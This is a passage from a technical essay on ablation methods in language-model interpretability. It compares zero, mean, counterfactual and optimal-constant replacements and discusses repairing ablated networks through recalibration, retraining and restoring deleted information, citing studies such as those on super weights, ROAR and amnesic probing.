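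The rank correlations show that spoofing changes the order of the components as well as the size of their gaps. If zeros inflated every gap by the same factor, zero ablation would rank the components in the same order as counterfactual ablation, but the two rankings differ considerably. Optimal ablation comes closest to the counterfactual ranking. This supports optimal ablation to the extent that one trusts counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the older measures where a good partner prompt exists.

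The gaps under the two methods differ more in size than the median suggests. The average gap under counterfactual ablation is more than eight times the average under optimal ablation, so a minority of components must have much larger gaps under counterfactual ablation.

Li and Janson found a similar pattern for whole circuits. They treated the model as a network of 32,491 edges, each carrying one component's output to one input of a later component, and ablated every edge outside a circuit. For circuits of 1,000 edges, the gap with optimal constants was 32% smaller than with counterfactual values, 62% smaller than with means and 88% smaller than with resampled values.

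The choice of replacement value also affected how good an earlier, hand-built circuit for this task looked. With the other methods, an automatic search found smaller circuits whose gaps were 84% to 85% lower than the hand-built circuit's. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. Li and Janson think the hand-built circuit contains most of the important components and that spoofing from the components outside it had hidden this. That is plausible, but the optimal constants could also have compensated for whatever the hand-built circuit lacked.

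In the factual-recall experiment, the best constant gave a clearer picture than noise did of where GPT-2 XL retrieves an answer. Li and Janson hid the subject using either the constant or noise, then restored the normal outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

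### When zeros and means disagree

Replacing a component's activation with zero is the same as replacing it with its mean when that mean is zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* explains the near-perfect correlation between the two methods in five of its seven models this way. The correlation was weaker in Gemma (0.766) and weakest in GPT-2 (0.541).

However, the "mean" in this experiment was a single number. The researchers averaged the activations of all units (here, coordinates of the residual stream) across all layers and set every ablated unit to the result. Positive and negative activations cancel in such an average, so it can be close to zero even when individual units have large means. In the five models with high correlations, the experiment compared zero with a number of about 0.0001 or less. The near-perfect agreement is therefore no evidence about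 what would happen if each unit were set to its own mean.

Replacing activations with their mean instead of zero narrowed the gap between selected and random units from 5.9 percentage points to 2.1. Zeroing the units that respond most to a grammatical rule lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. With the mean, the drops were 7.88 and 5.82. Both replacements are constants that carry equally little information, so lost information can explain at most 1.68 of the 5.82 points for random units. If the five models with tiny means behaved the same way under both methods, the drop for random units must have grown by about 14 points on average in GPT-2 and Gemma.

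The choice of replacement value can reverse a result. In an experiment on Gemma-2-2B, researchers measured a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing one attention head's output lowered the feature's average activity by 57%, while replacing the output with its mean raised it by 7%. Both ablations remove the same information, so losing that information cannot explain the drop.

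But the head may still have a role in the feature. If the feature depends linearly on the head's output, replacing that output with its mean necessarily leaves the feature's average activity unchanged, even if the head alone determines when the feature is active. To test the head's role, a researcher would have to check whether the feature still distinguishes repeated words from new ones.

### Conclusions that survive the change

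Li and Subramani found that circuits of individual MLP neurons were specific to their tasks, while circuits of heads and MLP blocks mostly were not, whether they ablated with zeros or means. They compared how much accuracy a task lost when its own circuit was ablated with how much it lost when other tasks' circuits were ablated. For neuron circuits, switching from zeros to means raised the difference from 29.4 to 36.1 points under one discovery method and from 26.8 to 30.7 under the other. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the difference rose only from 0.7 to 1.6 points under the first method and from 5.4 to 6.9 under the second.

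*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* also found similar drops on arithmetic questions, about 60% with zeros and 55% with means. The standard deviations were 4 and 9 points, so the results do not show that zeros were worse.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* found the same pattern of effects across replacement values, but the effects differed in size. The researchers ablated the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task and measured how far accuracy fell on other tasks of the same kind. The table gives the drops for Qwen2.5-32B in percentage points.

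| Kind of task | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Ablating the same neurons lowered accuracy on other kinds of task by 0.4 to 3.6 points with counterfactual values, and by only 0.6 or 0.7 points with either constant. The neurons mattered more for their own kind of task with all three methods, which is good evidence that they are specialised. But the effect of losing their information is at most the smaller of the two constant-value drops. For physical reasoning, that drop is 1.8 points, so misleading values caused at least 13.1 of the 14.9 points lost. The main figures therefore greatly overstate how much accuracy the model loses without the neurons' information.

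Huang keeps the replacement value fixed at zero and instead varies which heads are zeroed. Zeroing the five most important heads for a copying task did more damage on new data than zeroing matched control heads, which Huang drew 1,000 times. This rules out that zeroing any similar heads would do as much harm, but spoofing could still explain the damage, because zero may be an especially misleading value for those five.

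### A constant that brings a backup into play

The definition of a* doesn't require the constant to be near the component's natural activations. Gradient descent only minimizes loss, so it could find a strange value that makes later layers produce the right answer through an unusual computation. Li and Janson accept that the constant may be off-distribution because they think this matters only if later layers treat the new value differently from the old one.

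This addresses the concern about distance but not the one about unusual routes. A single constant cannot contain the answer to each prompt, but it can activate components that compute the answer from other sources. In the earlier example of a network trained with modules randomly switched off, zeroing the second module makes a third module take over. Zero could then be the best constant, and Δ_opt could be close to zero, even though the network uses the second module in every normal run.

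Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but think it is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. Evidence of self-repair makes this argument less convincing. In GPT-2 small, on the same task they studied, other heads preserve much of the correct name's lead over the wrong one when the main heads are removed. Δ_opt measures how well the model could do without a component's information, so it may be a poor guide to how much the model normally relies on that component.

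A researcher can search only among values that the component has produced, which keeps the constant natural on its own, though it can still conflict with the rest of the network's activations. By the same proof, the best of these values does no more damage than resampling does on average, so any excess damage from resampling is still spoofing.

### A constant that carries the usual answer

A constant carries no information about the particular input, but it can carry information about the task. Suppose a component alone decides between "yes" and "no", and the answer is "yes" for 90% of the prompts. The best constant makes the model give "yes" a probability of 0.9, and the loss is

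−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33

If the two answers were equally common, the best constant would give each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The component performs the same function in both cases but looks half as important in the first.

This isn't an error in the method, because learning the answer from the component helps less when the answer is nearly always "yes". Δ_opt is misleading only if the researcher treats it as a property of the component alone, rather than of the component on a particular set of prompts. Balancing the answers removes the problem for simple tasks. Testing the constant on new prompts guards against a different error, overfitting to the prompts used to find it. In the factual-recall experiment, Li and Janson found the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the other 40%.

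### Thousands of numbers tuned together

The risk grows when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit. Using one constant vector for each head and MLP block in GPT-2 small gives them 18,432 numbers to tune. Tuning these amounts to retraining some of the network's biases, which can change how the remaining components respond to their inputs. Δ_opt may then be small because the tuned constants have repaired the circuit, in which case it would understate the importance of the components outside it.

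Li and Janson limit how freely the constants can be tuned by using the same constant for a component at every position after the first. They decided against a separate constant for every edge, partly because it might increase what the model can compute. A further check would be to tune constants for randomly chosen circuits of the same size. If those circuits also recovered most of the performance, the recovery would be due to the tuning rather than the choice of circuit.

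Choosing which components to ablate can also hide important ones, even when the replacement constants are fixed. Suppose one component raises the right answer's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, so a search for a small circuit may discard both, even though ablating either one alone would change the score by 5.

Research that splits a network's weight matrices into small parts uses a stricter test that would expose this pair. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) counts a part as unimportant for an input only if removing it by any amount, together with any selection of the other unimportant parts, leaves the output unchanged. There are too many selections to try them all, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) draws some at random and uses gradient ascent to find others that do as much damage as possible.

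A circuit that passed such a test would be much more convincing than one that still works under a single joint ablation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because partly ablated networks contain the most combinations of activations that never occur together in the intact network. The search for the worst selection would favour the combinations that disrupt later layers.

### What counterfactual values give away

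Some researchers prefer counterfactual values, which come from real and closely matched prompts. Li and Janson object that these values depend on the input and so leave some information in place. In their second task, the model completes sentences such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. The matched prompt has 1801 instead of 1889, so the activations from it still contain the century and the subject of the sentence.

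Counterfactual values can do less damage than a constant simply because they remove less information. If they do more damage, as in the 1,000-edge circuits, spoofing must cause the extra damage, since the constant removes at least as much information.

When the matched prompt reverses the answer, a counterfactual value may remove no information. In the first model above, always swapping 9 and 11 gives a loss of 4, the worst result after zero ablation. All of that loss is spoofing, because the new value determines the old one exactly and a later layer adapted to the swap could undo it. The modularity experiments used matched prompts of this kind, while Li and Janson used random names, which do not indicate the opposite answer.

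Counterfactual values also depend on the two prompts matching token by token. If the prompts are "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of", the word "not" shifts every later token by one position, so the values for "city" replace those for "in". Li and Janson suggest that this is why resampling did relatively little damage in the task about years, where all prompts share a template, and much more in the task about names, where templates vary. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

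### Whether the ablation determines the task

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* argues against searching for a single correct ablation, because the ablation is part of what defines the task. In the task about names, replacing activations with their means over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the resulting circuit only has to choose between names. Replacing them with zeros also removes that information, so the circuit must include the components that make the model produce a name as well.

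Mixing zeros and resampled values can make a good method look bad. Researchers had tested circuit-finding algorithms on tiny transformers that they compiled from known programs, so they knew the correct circuits. They defined those circuits with zeros but ran the algorithms with resampled values, which preserve anything that all the inputs share. The algorithms seemed to miss parts of the circuits. When the paper used resampling both to define the circuits and to run the algorithms, and ablated edges throughout, all three algorithms found the correct circuits exactly.

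This argument supports stating the question first, but it doesn't support using zeros. The two circuits for the task about names differ because they were found for questions about different sets of inputs. The fact that a name comes next is information about the input only if the set also includes sentences that don't end in a name. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to predict a name can use a mixed set of sentences and find the best constant for that set. This removes the fact without the extra damage that zeros may do. Once the set of inputs is fixed, the proof applies, and any damage beyond Δ_opt is spoofing, whatever the researcher's purpose.

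Some questions are specifically about zeros, such as the one in *Thinking Sparks!* about removing heads completely. An engineer who plans to delete a head, however, can replace its output with a constant vector, added to the residual stream as a fixed bias, without computing the head. The relevant measure for the engineer is therefore the damage from the best constant.

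## Repairing the activations, retraining briefly and putting the information back

Even the best constant replacement usually does some damage, which could still come from lost information or from an unusual state in later layers. To find out which, a researcher can repair the ablated network and see what restores its performance. The repair can make later activations look normal without adding information about the input, or return the deleted information without making the activations look normal. Retraining can do both at once, so its results are harder to interpret.

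### Normal statistics without new information

To restore statistics, a researcher picks a layer after the ablation and runs the network on a calibration set, once normally and once with the ablation. Let μⱼ and sⱼ be the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j in the normal runs, and μ̃ⱼ and s̃ⱼ the same quantities in the ablated runs. On new inputs, the researcher replaces each ablated coordinate h̃ⱼ with

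ĥⱼ = μⱼ + sⱼ (h̃ⱼ − μ̃ⱼ) / s̃ⱼ

The correction applies the same shift and stretch to every input, so it cannot add information about a particular input. If performance returns, the information was still in the activations, in a form that later layers could not use. The one exception is that the normal means can encode the task's most common answer, so the calibration set should have balanced answers.

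A simpler version rescales the whole vector to the average length of natural activations. Restoring each activation's own length from before the ablation could return information about the input. Neither version works on the ablated component if the replacement is a constant, because a constant has no variation to rescale and shifting it to the natural mean is the same as mean ablation.

The clearest evidence comes from older image networks that use batch normalisation. LayerNorm computes a new mean and variance for every vector, but a trained network with batch normalisation uses a fixed mean and variance for each channel, stored during training. When engineers delete some of the network's filters, later activations change, but the network still normalises them with the stored values.

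In *EagleEye*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) deleted random sets of filters from MobileNet V1, a small image classifier. The pruned networks did very badly at first, and their accuracy hardly predicted how well they would do after further training (r = 0.079). Recalculating the networks' stored means and variances on a sample of training images, without changing any weights, raised the correlation to 0.793. This recalibration restored none of the deleted filters, so the first scores had mostly reflected outdated statistics.

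An even more dramatic case involves no deletion at all. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, took two separately trained image classifiers, matched up their neurons and averaged their weights. If two matched neurons have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

Var((X₁ + X₂) / 2) = ½(1 + ρ) Var(X)

The typical correlation was about 0.4, so an averaged neuron in the first layer keeps 70% of its variance. If each layer lost another 30%, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but Jordan and colleagues found that later activations became nearly constant.

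They then set each channel's mean and standard deviation to the averages of their values in the two original networks. For one pair of networks trained on small images, this raised the averaged network's accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the originals. For a larger network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, accuracy rose from below 1% to 56.5%, still about 20 points below the originals. A network with very low accuracy can therefore still contain most of the information required for its task.

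Simple rescaling is likely to help transformers less, because LayerNorm already removes a vector's overall length. When Jordan and colleagues used LayerNorm instead of batch normalisation, one averaged network scored 90.3% before repair and 93.2% after it. With batch normalisation, the score rose from 32.3% to 94.4%.

In damaged language models, too, activations can change in direction as well as length, and rescaling cannot undo a change of direction. Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, compared the residual streams of compressed models with those of the originals. In the models with high perplexity, the stream had shrunk, turned in a different direction, or both.

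Matching each coordinate's mean and spread can change an activation's direction, but it does not restore the natural combinations of coordinates. In the earlier example of two strongly correlated coordinates, (11, 9) was very unusual even though 11 and 9 were both ordinary values. If performance stays low after this repair, the cause may be an unnatural combination rather than lost information. Sink tokens also need their own statistics, for the same reason they need their own means.

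### Restoring one activation after deleting one weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting a single weight can ruin a language model. In Llama-7B, this *super weight* connects one neuron of an early MLP block to one coordinate of the residual stream, where it helps produce a massive activation. Deleting the weight made that activation 75% smaller. They then deleted the weight but restored the activation to its usual value in the layer where it first appears.

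| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.11% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 69.22% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight deleted | 35.14% | 1,211 | 764 |
| Super weight deleted, activation restored | 50.09% | 721 | 476 |

The restored activation has practically the same value for every prompt, so the performance it recovers was not lost because the model lacked information about the input. Yu and colleagues put the recovery at about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure calls for caution because two of the seven scores matched their original values to two decimal places, while none of the others came close. The other five tests together recovered only about 31% of their lost accuracy. Restoring the activation reversed about 10% of the rise in loss on both collections of text.

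The remaining damage may not be lost information either. The super weight contributes to the same coordinate of the block's output at every token, and deleting it changes only that coordinate. If the restored value was exact, the remaining damage must come from that coordinate at other tokens, possibly including a second attention sink. Setting the coordinate to its usual mean at those tokens would show whether its variation mattered.

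Without its super weight, Llama-7B answers like a model that lacks information. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the ablated model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Low-confidence, generic answers therefore don't prove that an ablation removed knowledge.

It is unclear how many models have super weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the locations Yu and colleagues published. In five other models, deleting the two largest weights did nothing. This is weak evidence that those five lack super weights, because a super weight need not be the largest weight. Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in activations.

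Zagitov and colleagues found that preserving the super weight is not enough to keep a compressed layer working. They compressed the LLaMA2-7B matrix that contains the super weight by keeping only the matrix's strongest components. Recovering the super weight took at least 1,500 components, and recovering all the weights that mattered for the activations took nearly all of them. The results were similar for a layer with no super weight.

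### Control ablations of equal size

If an ablation does more damage than other changes of the same size, size alone cannot explain the damage. The usual control adds or substitutes a random vector of the same length, but this often produces less natural activations than the ablation does.

Natural activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in most others, while a random vector spreads evenly over all of them. Suppose an activation has 100 independent coordinates, ten with a variance of 9.1 and 90 with a variance of 0.1. Its typical distance from the mean is 10, and only 9% of the squared distance comes from the 90 quiet coordinates. In a random vector of length 10, they account for 90%. For a move r of length L in a random direction, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is

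E[D²] = L² × (average of 1/σⱼ²)

Here this gives D ≈ 30. Mean ablation moves the activation just as far in ordinary distance, but its D is only about 10.

Massive activations make the mismatch much worse. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's activation vector has a length of nearly 3,000, almost all of it in two coordinates. A random vector of that length would put values of about 46 in all 4,096 coordinates, most of which normally hold values below 1.

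A less natural control is not always more harmful, because later layers may ignore directions in which activations hardly vary. The control can therefore be too harsh or too lenient. Kousar and Zia's shuffled disturbances, described earlier, have a similar weakness, since shuffling can move a large change into a coordinate that normally hardly varies. A better control rescales the difference between two natural activations to the right length, which keeps the change in directions that normally vary.

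Another option is a matched donor, an activation from a similar prompt. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) compared donors with random vectors in Pythia-160M, using the name-completion task from the earlier experiments, in which a sentence mentions Mary once and John twice and the correct next word is Mary. Early in training, the model prefers the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with either the activation from a prompt that has "Alice" in that place or a random vector of the original length. The table gives the change in the correct name's lead over the repeated one.

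| Replacement | Early in training (normal lead −0.753) | After training (normal lead 3.790) |
|---|---|---|
| Donor at the second "John" | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Random vector at the second "John" | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| Random vector just after the first "John" | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The donor, a real activation, had nearly the same average effect as the random vector, which is nothing like one. After training, both left a lead of about −0.33. A model without information about which name occurred twice should have a lead near zero, so losing that information could explain most of the drop.

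The last row is a reason for caution, because a random vector at a position meant as a control did even more damage. The token there may carry information about the name before it, or the random vector may have disrupted later layers. A large drop under random replacement does not show which. Dahiya and Blondin rely instead on the finding that only the effect at the second "John" changed sign during training.

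Donors also have a weakness, because "Alice" could have become a competing answer. For a later experiment on attention heads, Dahiya and Blondin averaged each head's output over many prompts with two different names, in both orders, so that no single name remained. The correct name's lead over the repeated name can grow just because the repeated name's score falls, so they also measured the correct name's lead over an unrelated third name. Replacing the selected heads' outputs early in training improved the lead over the repeated name in all four models. The improvement in the lead over the third name was statistically clear in only two.

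Researchers who ablate sparse-autoencoder features can use other features as controls instead of random vectors. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned first, and the probability of the answer fell sharply. Removing other active features whose combined contribution had the same length barely changed that probability.

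This result rules out size as the explanation, but not spoofing. Features that are active in both situations may be active on almost every prompt. If so, removing them would take away a constant that later layers depend on. Replacing them with their average values would test this.

Matching the number of features is a weaker control, since removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that respond to ungrammatical sentences and compared removing them with removing the same number of random features. The selected features often had the larger effect, but they were rarely specific to errors. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the selected features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263 and that of grammatical ones by 0.229. Removing the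 random features lowered both by about 0.02. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena passed all the tests for specificity, and only in GPT-2.

### Retraining after the removal

Retraining lets a network adapt to the altered values. If it then performs well, the information it needed must still have been available.

The best-known example removes parts of images instead of activations. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained from scratch on the damaged photographs, reached 63.53%. So at most about 13 of the 76 points were lost because such a network could no longer get the information it needed from the image.

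Hooker, Erhan and colleagues also tested their method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), on artificial data. Each example had 16 features, which all shared a source of noise, but only four depended on the label. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, probably because the model had used those features to cancel the shared noise in the other four. A retrained model lost no accuracy until they began removing the informative features, which took away information that retraining could not replace.

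Good performance after retraining does not show that the original network could do without the deleted part, because the new network may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one they set out to explain.

Accuracy after retraining also depends on how redundant the removed information was. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each bird photograph before training. Accuracy was 71% when the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Scattered deletions leave neighbouring pixels that carry similar information. For the same reason, blurring a map of pixel importance improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the network. A control for a retraining test should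 therefore match the removed information in redundancy as well as size.

Engineers often retrain language models after deleting whole layers, which is the same as setting those layers' contributions to zero. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, call this retraining "healing". They trained small additions to the pruned models' weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. One of their methods removes the layers that change the residual stream's direction least, and a simpler one removes the deepest layers except the last. Before healing, the simpler method quickly reduced Llama-2-70B to near-random answers on two question-answering tests. After healing, it did about as well as the other method.

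Gromov and colleagues take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch between the remaining layers and does not teach new knowledge. Their interpretation is plausible for factual questions, since so little general text is unlikely to contain many of the answers. It is less clear for skills. Scores on mathematics and common-sense problems fell as soon as they removed any layers, even with healing, but for mathematics this may be because web text is a poor way to restore the ability.

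The result also depends on the measure. Healed Llama-2 models still fell suddenly to chance on factual questions once about half the layers were removed, whereas their loss on web text rose smoothly.

Training on the task itself makes relearning much more likely. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) healed Llama-3-8B on the training questions of each benchmark after deleting layers. Two ways of choosing which layers to delete gave similar scores after healing when a quarter of the layers were gone, but the choice still mattered when half were gone, so this training could not make up for every deletion.

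Retraining can even rebuild what the researcher deleted. When Zagitov and colleagues fine-tuned a compressed LLaMA2-7B, the super weight returned to within 0.0001 of its original value. Gromov and colleagues suggest training a pruned model to reproduce the original's activations after the deleted layers. This might repair the model better, but it would be a bad test because it trains the remaining layers to compute what the deleted layers computed.

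A diagnostic test should therefore restrict which parameters retraining can change. The strictest version trains only the scale and shift constants (γ and β) of later normalisation steps, which leaves the network little room to learn a new way of finding the information. Allowing small changes to whole weight matrices gives it more room. The researcher should also retrain the intact network in the same way, since the extra training may improve it too.

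As a further control, the researcher can remove the information from the input. In the task about names, the researcher could change the second "John" to a third name, so that nothing in the sentence indicates which of the first two names to choose. If a network retrained on these sentences recovers as much as the ablated one, it has learned a shortcut, such as giving the more common answer. If only the ablated network recovers, the information was still available to it, though perhaps by a route the intact network never used.

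A failure to recover doesn't prove that information was lost either, because the restrictions may be too tight or badly chosen. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the supposed super weights of an intact model, up to 8,192 weights, its accuracy on science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised accuracy to 64%.

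### Returning only the deleted information

The most direct way to test whether a network fails because it lost information is to restore that information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property of a word from its final activation, deleted the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until new classifiers did no better than always guessing the most common value. They then measured how often BERT's output layer still predicted the right word.

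One of the two controls deletes the same number of random directions. The other attaches the true value of the property to the damaged activation, as 32 extra numbers, and retrains the output layer. The intact model's accuracy was about 94% for every property.

| Property | Possible values | Directions deleted (of 768) | Accuracy after deletion | Random directions deleted | Property returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
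| Grammatical relation | 41 | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 45 | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Basic part of speech | 12 | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 19 | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

The result for basic parts of speech is the most convincing. Deleting information about them did far more damage than deleting random directions, and putting it back repaired the damage. For grammatical relations, the deletion left only 30 directions, so even random deletions ruined the model. Putting back the information about the relation left accuracy about 20 points below normal, which suggests that the deletion had also removed other information.

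The fair baseline is slightly higher than 94%. Attaching the property to intact activations and retraining raised accuracy by three or four points, because the model received a perfect label as well as its own estimate. The effect was larger when BERT had to predict a hidden word. Restoring the word's basic part of speech gave 66.5% accuracy, compared with 57.0% for the intact model.

In that version of the task, the procedure for grammatical relations removed everything from the activation, and accuracy fell to 4.7%. Putting the relation back raised it to 20.5%, which is the accuracy that the label and the retraining can achieve when no other information is left.

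Retraining the output layer is the weak point of the test, because performance may recover partly through the layer adapting to the damaged activations. A researcher can check this by attaching shuffled labels instead of the true ones and retraining in the same way. Any recovery with shuffled labels comes from adaptation, so only the additional recovery with true labels comes from the returned information.

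Deleting hundreds of directions for a simple property is also excessive. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes all linearly readable information about a property while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. For a property with two values, let c be its covariance with each coordinate, μ the mean activation and S the activations' covariance matrix. LEACE replaces x with

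x′ = x − c · cᵀS⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀS⁻¹c)

The new activation has no covariance with the property, so a linear classifier can predict the property no better with it than without it. For the start of a phrase, this removes only one direction, compared with the 36 that Elazar and colleagues deleted. A property with k values requires removing at most k − 1 directions, so grammatical relations would require at most 40 instead of 738. Removing so few directions makes it much easier to attribute the damage to the property.

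Even the smallest change can produce unnatural activations. If a property divides the activations into two separate clusters, LEACE gives both the same mean, which may lie in the gap between the original clusters. Information about the property can also survive nonlinearly. For instance, if one cluster is more spread out than the other, a later MLP block could detect that difference.

Researchers can also return information to an ablated component without retraining. They replace its activation with the average over inputs that share some property with the current input, then repeat the run with the average for a different value of that property. Both replacements are the same kind of average, so neither is likely to be much more natural than the other. If the correct average restores performance and the overall mean does not, the network may have been missing information about the property.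 But the overall mean may also do harm because it lies between the clusters of activations for different values of the property. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to compare the correct average with the constant that performs best.
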